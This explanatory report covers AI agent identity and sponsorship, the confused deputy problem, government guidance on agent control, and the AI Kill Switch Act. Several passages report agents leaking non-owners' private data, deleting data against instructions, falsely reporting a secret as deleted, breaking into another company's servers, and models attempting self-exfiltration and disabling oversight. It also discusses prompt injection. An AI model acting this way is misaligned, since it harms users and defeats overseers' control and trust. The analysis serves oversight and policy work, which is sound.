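Agents sometimes pass work to other agents. If the invoice agent asks a second agent to look up a tax code, the "act" claim can contain the earlier actor inside the current one, so the log shows the whole chain. Under the standard, the receiving system must base its access decision only on the current actor and the token's main claims. An investigator can therefore see that a poorly trusted agent began the chain, but a ledger that follows the standard would not refuse the request for that reason.

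### Nobody's name at two in the morning

The example above assumes that Dana asked for something, but no one does when an email starts the invoice agent overnight. The company could have the agent act under its own name alone, so that the log lists only invoice-agent-07. Alternatively, the head of accounts payable could grant a standing authorisation, and each token would then include her name.

The second arrangement gives investigators someone to call, but they could easily misread the log. They might take "On behalf of the head of accounts payable" to mean that she made the request, although she was asleep and has never heard of the invoice. A clearer log would have one field for the person who asked, left blank for overnight work, and another for the person who answers for the agent.

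Microsoft makes a similar distinction in Entra, the service that many companies use to manage staff logins. Its Agent ID product gives AI agents their own identities, and offers different access policies for agents that act on behalf of a user and autonomous agents with no user present. Autonomous agents are linked to a person through a register kept by the company using the agent, so the value of that link depends on whether the register is up to date.

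### Microsoft's named sponsors

Every agent identity in Entra must have a sponsor when somebody creates it. The sponsor answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. Microsoft uses "owner" for a different person, the technical administrator:

| Microsoft's term | Required? | What this person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Yes | Request access for the agent, disable it, delete it in a way that others can reverse, and name new sponsors |
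| Owner | No | Change its settings and credentials, disable or delete it, and restore it |
| Manager | No | Request access for the agent's user account, but not change or delete the agent |

With this split, a business manager does not have to handle credentials and can stop the agent without waiting for IT. Microsoft's documentation lists switching a disabled agent back on among the sponsor's powers in one place but reserves it for owners in another.

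The named sponsor may still be the wrong person. When a user creates an agent through an application and does not choose a sponsor, Entra makes that user the sponsor. The developer who set up the invoice agent could then have to answer for ledger entries she isn't trained to judge. A company can also name a group as sponsor, which gives every member a sponsor's powers. In a group of 40, somebody is probably at work when the agent misbehaves, but each member may assume that a colleague is dealing with it.

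Disabling an agent in Entra also has no effect on keys from elsewhere, such as the Railway token that the PocketOS agent used.

Agent ID has been in general release since April 2026, and workflows for changing sponsors since May, according to Microsoft (2026). In November, Microsoft (2026) announced that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, a related product for monitoring them, in about six months. Microsoft listed "who owns each agent" among the questions this number raised. The count comes from Microsoft, which sells the product, and does not show how many sponsors have ever looked at what their agents do. Gerke reports in *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* that a feature to automate the management of agent identities from creation to removal was starting only as a public preview.

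### NIST's work on agent identity

Companies that use several suppliers need these systems to be able to read one another's tokens. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Shapira and colleagues note that its priorities include agent identity, authorisation and security. NIST's cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper that month and asked for comments on a possible project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents.

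Both are early steps towards a standard, and neither gives companies finished rules for what an agent's token must contain or a test that a product can pass. For now, companies have to build on general standards such as RFC 8693, which predates the use of language models to run ledgers.

### When the sponsor leaves

Suppose the head of accounts payable, who sponsors the invoice agent, leaves the company on a Friday. The agent will still process invoices that night.

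Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* explains that when an agent's sponsor leaves the company, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. Unless the company has set up notifications, the manager isn't told. The agent keeps its permissions, and the manager now responsible for it may not know it exists.

Simform, a software company that writes about Microsoft's products, argues that the transfer is less automatic than this, and that sponsorship moves only if an administrator has added a transfer task to the company's workflow for departing staff. Microsoft lists such a task, alongside two that send emails about the change, but this does not show whether the transfer would happen without the task. A company can find out by giving a test agent a test sponsor and then removing the sponsor's account.

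The agent keeps running whether Simform or Microsoft's overview is right about who the register lists. According to Simform, it may still be somebody who has left, while Microsoft's overview says it is a manager, who may never have heard of the agent.

Stopping the agent automatically would also have a drawback. If it worked only with tokens in the departing employee's name, closing her account would end its access, and the company could find 2,400 unprocessed invoices on Monday morning. Staff might then reopen her account to get the invoices processed, which would be worse.

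A sensible compromise is to let the agent continue for a week after its sponsor leaves, with payments above a low limit on hold. It would then lose its right to change the ledger unless a new sponsor has accepted the job by name. The new sponsor should receive a list of the systems the agent can change and instructions for stopping it. She should also check whether the agent still needs all of its access, because the old sponsor may have approved some of it for a project that has ended.

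### The confused deputy

An agent with a clear identity and a diligent sponsor can still use its authority for the wrong person. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. He described a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept statistics on its own use. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had no right to change that file told the compiler to save some output there, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

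The compiler had permission to write to the file for its own purposes, and it used that permission to carry out the user's request. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but not whether the user could, so neither had to break into anything.

The invoice agent is in the same position. A fraudster posing as Miller Plumbing cannot change the supplier file, but the agent can, and it reads the fraudster's email. Prompt injection is one way to exploit this. A colleague may also bypass access limits without meaning to. If a warehouse worker without access to the supplier file asks the agent for a supplier's bank details, he may get them, because the file's software checks only whether the agent has access.

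Shapira and colleagues tested how agents respond to such people. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had their own email accounts, memory and wide control of the computers they ran on. Some tried to make the agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5.

The agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners, including strangers whom the owners had never mentioned. They mainly refused when a request looked obviously suspicious. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, followed by the full text of nine. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number but then forwarded the full email containing it, along with bank and medical details.

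In a third case, a non-owner asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single messages, so it wiped its own email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

Some requests failed. When a non-owner asked one agent for a meeting with its owner, the agent treated the request as suspicious and refused to arrange it, but disclosed the owner's private email address in the process.

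Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so their results show that these failures can happen but not how often. Their agents also had far broader access than a careful company would allow, and people started most of the actions. An overnight agent might do worse because no owner is present to notice an odd request, or better because it has fewer tools.

Delegation tokens partly solve this problem. If the agent must present a token naming the person who made the request, access to the supplier file can depend on that person's permissions as well as the agent's. The warehouse worker's request then fails, whatever he writes to the model. RFC 8693 provides a place for both names, but the company has to decide how their permissions combine and set this up itself. The software around the agent, not the model, must also establish who is asking. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating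 a displayed name as proof of authority.

This remedy does not work for Miller's email because Miller has no account at the company. Nobody can issue a token in Miller's name, so the agent has to act on its own authority. The company can still limit that authority when an outside email starts the job. For example, the agent's token might allow it to enter an invoice but not to change a supplier's details.

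### A correct name on a wrong action

A valid token proves who is acting and what the login server has allowed, but not that the action is sensible. Dana's token was valid when the agent entered 14,500 euros, and it would have been equally valid for the right amount, so the ledger could not use the token to detect the error. That takes a separate check on the action itself, such as the one Kaul and colleagues propose between access and execution.

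Good identity records can make a wrong entry more convincing. An auditor who sees a named agent, a named clerk and a valid signature may assume that somebody reviewed the amount. If the log records only that the agent had permission, it should not have a field called "approved by".

The named person may also take the blame without having had any real control. A sponsor with 200 agents cannot know what each did last night. If she has no time to read the logs, and her employer would object to her disabling an agent that saves it money, naming her as the sponsor adds very little oversight.

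Shambaugh wants platforms to have a duty to enforce rules that make operators liable and let people trace an agent to its owner. Inside a company this is fairly simple, because the ledger can refuse any agent that is not in the register. This is harder on GitHub, which accepts accounts from strangers, many of whom have good reasons not to use their real names. GitHub could ask for an operator's name and keep it private unless the agent did harm, whereas Wikipedia requires a bot's page to identify its operator. Shambaugh concedes that people can run open models on their own computers, where model companies cannot control them, and somebody who wants to hide could give a false name.

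If MJ Rathbun had been linked to a named operator, it would probably still have published its attack, since the operator says nobody read the post first. But Shambaugh could have written to the operator that morning and asked for the post to come down, instead of waiting six days for an anonymous message.

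## Government guidance and the bills that would require a shutdown mechanism

Shambaugh had no way to make anyone stop the agent that attacked him. During 2026, governments published advice on keeping control of agents, and members of the US Congress proposed laws that would require a way to shut down the most powerful models. Late in the year, most of these measures were still advice or draft law. The European Union already had binding rules on human oversight but had postponed when they would start to apply.

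The government guidance is mainly for organisations that build or run agents, whereas the best-known American bill covers the companies that develop the models. If the overnight invoice agent goes wrong, the company running it needs to stop only that agent. A government order to the model's developer could also stop it, along with every other agent that uses the same model.

### Five kinds of risk

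The Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. The agencies belong to Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose intelligence partnership goes by the name Five Eyes. They sort the risks into five kinds:

| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
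| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | A calendar bot can read everybody's meetings |
| Design and configuration | Software checks permissions only at start-up, or agents are poorly separated | A support agent relies on an old permission after an attacker has taken over one of its components |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent told to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
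| Structural | An error spreads through connected agents and tools | One agent invents an answer and the others accept it |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment, and the logs do not show which one made the mistake |

The PocketOS deletion involved two of these risks: a privilege risk, because the token allowed more than Crane realised, and a behaviour risk, because the agent went looking for the token.

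The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate privilege risk with an invented company that lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. The company gives the agent broad access to the finance system, email and contracts to avoid delays, and reviews these permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing its job.

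This is another case of the confused deputy problem, but here the attacker gets in through a tool that nobody thought worth protecting. A permission check at every call would have let the commands through, as it would have at PocketOS. To stop them, the company would have needed to narrow the agent's permissions or have a person approve changes to contracts.

### Approval, responsibility and stopping

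The agencies recommend that an agent's designers or operators, not the agent itself, decide when it needs human approval. That counts against the design by Bandara and colleagues, in which the model judges whether its own action is irreversible. The agencies do accept a second agent as a checker, an arrangement much like Claude Code's auto mode. They would let several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions and would add a person when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents is less reassuring if they all run on the same model, since they may make the same mistake.

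Their examples of actions that need a person's approval include resetting a system and deleting critical records. They would also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In another of their scenarios, which illustrates the risk, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch on every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, although the employee has no authority over those logs.

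The agencies advise organisations to specify in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. They also advise keeping a register of agents, comparing it regularly with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any that are missing from it. This comparison would reveal unregistered agents, but not a registered agent whose sponsor had left, unless someone also checked the sponsors' names.

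The advice on stopping agents is spread across several lists. People should be able to interrupt a running task, and an agent should stop and ask when it is uncertain. Software should automatically reduce the permissions of an agent that behaves unexpectedly. Organisations should also rehearse how they would contain a compromised agent and recover from the damage. The guidance gives no procedure for cancelling work that an agent has already queued in other systems, such as the plumber's payment.

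### Only low-risk tasks

The strictest recommendation, on the first page of the introduction, is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since the organisation may be able to simplify or drop it. For example, a company might ask its large suppliers for invoices in a structured electronic format, which ordinary software can enter without a model.

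The overnight invoice agent would not meet this standard. The ledger holds sensitive information, and a wrong entry can lead to a payment the company never gets back. The agent could still prepare entries for a clerk to approve in the morning.

Much of the guidance nonetheless explains how to control high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks. They recommend adding access and autonomy in stages, and taking them away after failures. They urge caution because small changes in wording can alter a test's result, and tests only partly reproduce real conditions. Until testing methods mature, they want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

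A company may also misjudge which tasks are low-risk. In September 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, published a way to rank defensive security actions by risk to find the safest ones to automate. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the safest are often tasks that advise a person instead of changing a system. Dave Chismon of the NCSC said more research was needed on how to prove that an action is low-risk. One open question is whether AI can examine a program and show every network call it could make.

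### What the British advice of August 2026 added

In May the NCSC summarised the Five Eyes guidance for British organisations. It warned that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Several incidents followed in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised, and the NCSC published further advice on 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

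The August advice is for organisations building environments where agents will have a lot of autonomy, so it goes beyond the low-risk tasks recommended in May. Under the advice, an organisation first decides how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk to accept. The more autonomy the agent has, the more the organisation should rely on controls outside the model, because the model's own safeguards can fail or an attacker can get round them.

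Agents should always run in a sandbox. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running on the organisation's own machines. An agent that fetches suppliers' emails from an online mailbox could not work at the strictest level, so the company would have to list the few connections the agent needs and block the rest. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in a sandbox and recommends several layers of isolation.

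Some of the advice fits failures from earlier in the year:

- Important instructions can disappear when software compresses the context window, as Summer Yue believed had happened to hers. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions during long tasks, but also tells organisations not to "rely on prompting alone".
- Organisations may want to run an agent during office hours at first, when staff are there to notice mistakes, and move to nights and weekends once the controls have worked.
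- Other people should be able to tell whose agent is contacting them, for example from its network address or from identifying information in its messages. The Wikimedia Foundation had to work this out for itself.
- An organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Because ending the agent's process may not be enough, Turner reports, the controls should also cut its network access and its connection to the model.

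For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight, with real-time monitoring and named people responsible for the agent. It distinguishes approving actions in advance from watching the agent and intervening. Neither helps much if people let dangerous actions through, as many of Anthropic's testers did.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates digital services there, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, like the Five Eyes guidance, but it covers governance in general, while the Five Eyes guidance focuses on cyber security. Singapore's framework advises organisations to choose suitable uses for an agent, limit what it can access, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life, and help its users act responsibly.

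The clearest difference between Singapore's framework and the Five Eyes guidance is responsibility for users. The Five Eyes agencies write for developers, vendors and operators and give little space to the people who work alongside an agent. Under Singapore's framework, these people, such as the clerks at the company with the invoice agent, should know what the agent can change and be trained to use it. The framework also leaves organisations to set limits that suit each use, whereas the Five Eyes agencies would confine agents to low-risk work for now.

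### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

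Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Neither article mentions agents. Whether the articles apply depends on a system's purpose, and autonomy by itself doesn't make a system high-risk. The listed purposes include hiring, managing workers, assessing people's creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure, and the Act separately covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, but the invoice agent would not, even though it changes thousands of records with nobody watching.

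The agent's legal status could change with its tasks. If the company also let it set credit limits for individual customers from their payment histories, it would probably be assessing creditworthiness, and the duties on high-risk systems would apply. A company that gives an agent a new tool therefore has to check the legal effects as well as the security risks.

The duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Companies will therefore have run many such agents for more than a year before they have to comply.

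Even then, no one may be awake to press the stop button. The Act requires stronger or weaker oversight depending on the system's risk, autonomy and context, so a deployer that runs an agent overnight will have to decide whether an on-call employee is enough. That employee's authority under Article 26 would at least settle one problem from the Knight Capital case, where engineers had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router.

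### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, shortly after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would apply to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices, but only if the company offers the technology to others, for example through an API, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

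Within 90 days, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules that require these companies to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the technology down.

The department could order a company to do any of these after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and the government would have no switch of its own or direct access to the company's servers.

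The bill covers four kinds of incident. In the first, a model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, it hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The third is conduct that neither the developer nor the operator intended and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Incidents during structured testing do not count.

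A company would have 15 days to report an incident. After an order, it would have to preserve the model and its operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer from the department within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions.

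The revenue test leaves a gap if "such technology" means one particular model, because a model released this year earned nothing last year and would not be covered until its second year. If the phrase means all of a company's large models together, the biggest developers would be covered from the start. The department could settle this in the annual update to the definitions that the bill requires.

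On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Otherwise he would have to start again in the next Congress. But he would have more influence then, because House Democrats had elected him to their fourth-highest post.

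### Two other American bills and a British refusal

The Stop Rogue AI Act is more relevant to a company with a faulty agent. The bipartisan bill, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards and best practices for controlling AI agents, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. That would add to the institute's existing work on agent identity. Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's backers in the House, complained that agents were "running loose in our networks" and that nobody could verify who had built them.

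Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September, saying people must remain in control of complex AI systems. Eight days earlier, the Senate had blocked an attempt to speed through a separate bill of the same name. ITPro wrote that it could be months before the president signed any such bill.

Congress is also arguing about whether federal rules should replace state rules. The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, would have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would let states keep stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum standard and would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

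Hale (2026) reported in *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'* that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. The objection in the headline is that Britain would still face systems created in the United States. A British law could bind companies that offer their models in Britain, but it would have much less power over a model that an American company runs on American servers for customers elsewhere.

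### Who could order a shutdown, and for what

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use the switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who gives the order and who carries it out, but much less clear about when a shutdown would be justified.

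The bill's loss-of-control scenario is a problem because it has no minimum level of harm. Summer Yue's agent deleted email after she had told it to wait. Deleting the email was arguably a goal that its operator did not intend, so a literal reading of the bill could give the government grounds to act against the model's developer over the deleted email. A sensible official would not do so, and the bill requires any order to be proportionate. But officials would have to use the same wording to distinguish an ordinary mistake from a real loss of control in cases where the answer is less obvious, and the bill gives them little guidance.

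In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the measure is far more likely to be misused by officials or to create new problems than to solve cyber intrusions. The bill provides for court review and a report to Congress. However, a company's first appeal goes to the department that issued the order, and a wrongly stopped model could stay off for weeks while judges considered the case.

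The sponsors can reply that the government already stops models under laws written for other purposes. When Anthropic's most capable models went offline in June, the government had "to awkwardly use an export law", according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). A dedicated law would at least set out grounds, deadlines and a route to court.

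The bill does not clearly cover the June case, which weakens that reply. Lieu's office says the government acted because the models were so good at hacking, but the bill counts a dangerous capability as an incident only if the model hides it. It is also unclear whether the bill covers the Hugging Face case. Broadband Breakfast points out that the case began in an internal test with an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached another company's servers. Lieu's office says the bill addresses both events.

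One explanation is that the bill was written before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The date also weakens the complaint in Reason that the bill may be a hasty reaction to a single incident, although the sponsors did use the incident to promote it.

### Whether the order would come in time

An emergency order would be too slow to prevent most of the damage in the cases described so far. The PocketOS agent did its damage in nine seconds, and Knight Capital's router did its damage in 45 minutes. Before giving an order, the department would have to hear about the incident, decide that it met the definition and consult two other officials. A company may not know what its own agents have done. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the breach of the Medicare portal.

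A government order makes more sense if the danger continues, such as when a model keeps attacking other companies' systems and its developer refuses to withdraw it. The duty to have a working shutdown mechanism could help more often, because the developer can use the mechanism without waiting for the government. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, argues for this duty in the announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, on the grounds that no law currently guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

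Thierer answers that companies could meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer, leaving the public with "a sort of false baseline of safety". The Knight Capital case gives this worry some support, because the firm's staff certified that it complied with a rule when it did not. But Knight fell short of the legal minimum, and nothing suggests that it would have been more careful without one.

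Regular tests would help with both problems. The bill provides for an audit after a company has carried out an order, but it does not require companies to test their shutdown beforehand. The department could require such tests in its rules. OpenAI had an automatic stop in September 2026, but it learned only when an agent got online that the stop did not work.

### Services that depend on the model

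Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that if a model suddenly becomes unavailable, the work built on it could stop overnight. Officials could cause economic harm by using a shutdown switch too readily. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models and have less money to pay for several. A model can become unavailable even without a new law, as Fable 5 did for 19 days in June and July.

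The bill partly addresses this problem. When the department writes its rules, it must consider measures short of a full shutdown, such as slowing the model down or disabling one capability. It must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Lieu's office says the bill would establish a "graduated response framework", but the text only requires the department to consider one.

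None of this gives users a minimum notice period. A developer would have to tell them about an order as soon as practicable, which could be after their agents had stopped. Jobs such as database migrations therefore have to be safe to interrupt, which is sensible anyway because a model can also go offline in an ordinary outage.

An earlier version of the model is a useful substitute only if it doesn't share the fault. The company would also need to test the earlier version on its own invoices, because its trial before going live used the newer model. Guccione advises companies to list the models they use, the work that depends on each and the data they connect to. Barlet recommends having an alternative supplier. For the invoice agent, the simplest fallback is to hold new invoices in a queue for the clerks, who would need to know which ones to enter first.

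Supporters of the bill say that control will help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues in the sponsors' announcement that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in markets where failure is expensive. Barlet worries about disruption but thinks clear requirements would make companies more willing to invest. Thierer expects the reverse. Neither side offers a measurement of the effect, which probably depends on how often the government would use its power.

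### Copies beyond the developer's reach

A developer can switch off a model that runs on servers it owns or rents, but not copies that other people have downloaded. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point tells ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down".

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The bill would cover these developers only if they also offered the model through an API or a hosted service. A covered developer would have to be able to shut down "such technology", but it is unclear whether that includes copies on other people's computers. If it does, a developer that has published its weights cannot comply; otherwise, a shutdown would leave those copies running. The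 bill would require the department to take account of how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions.

The same problem would arise if a model copied itself to outside servers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, says in the sponsors' announcement that models have tried to do this in controlled tests, and have also tried to disable their oversight. The bill's definition of loss of control includes a model gaining access to its own weights without permission. But once a copy is running elsewhere, shutting down the developer's servers would not stop it, and the department would have to deal with whoever owns the other machines.

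The law would still have some use despite this objection, though it could achieve less. The largest models need a lot of expensive hardware, so relatively few people can run a copy even if they obtain one. Most businesses also use these models through the developer's service or a cloud company. A shutdown order would affect those businesses, including the ones whose agents had done nothing wrong.

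### Stopping a model and stopping one agent

Lieu's office justifies the bill by pointing to the shift from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions, such as carrying out financial transactions. The bill's main duties would not fall on the company whose ledger an agent is changing. That company operates a system that includes a large model, but it normally doesn't sell access to the model or earn $500 million from it.

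| | A developer stops a model | A company stops one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The developer, by its own choice or on a government order | The agent's owner or the staff on duty |
| What stops | Output from the model for some or all of its users | That agent's tool calls, processes and credentials |
| What may continue | Downloaded copies, and scripts or payments that agents have already started | Every other agent that uses the model |

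The guidance and the bill overlap where the bill requires a developer to be able to suspend a single account, which would let it cut off one customer's agents without stopping everyone else's. If the company ran its invoice and customer-service agents through the same account, it would lose both. The developer also cannot see which ledger entries are wrong or cancel the morning's payment run, so the company still has to complete the other stages of a shutdown.

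In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, ITPro reports. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The company sells data security software, so it has an interest in the result, and some of those organisations may have a shutdown mechanism that they have never tested. The AI Kill Switch Act would not directly lower the 79% figure, because its shutdown requirement would apply to the companies that develop the models.
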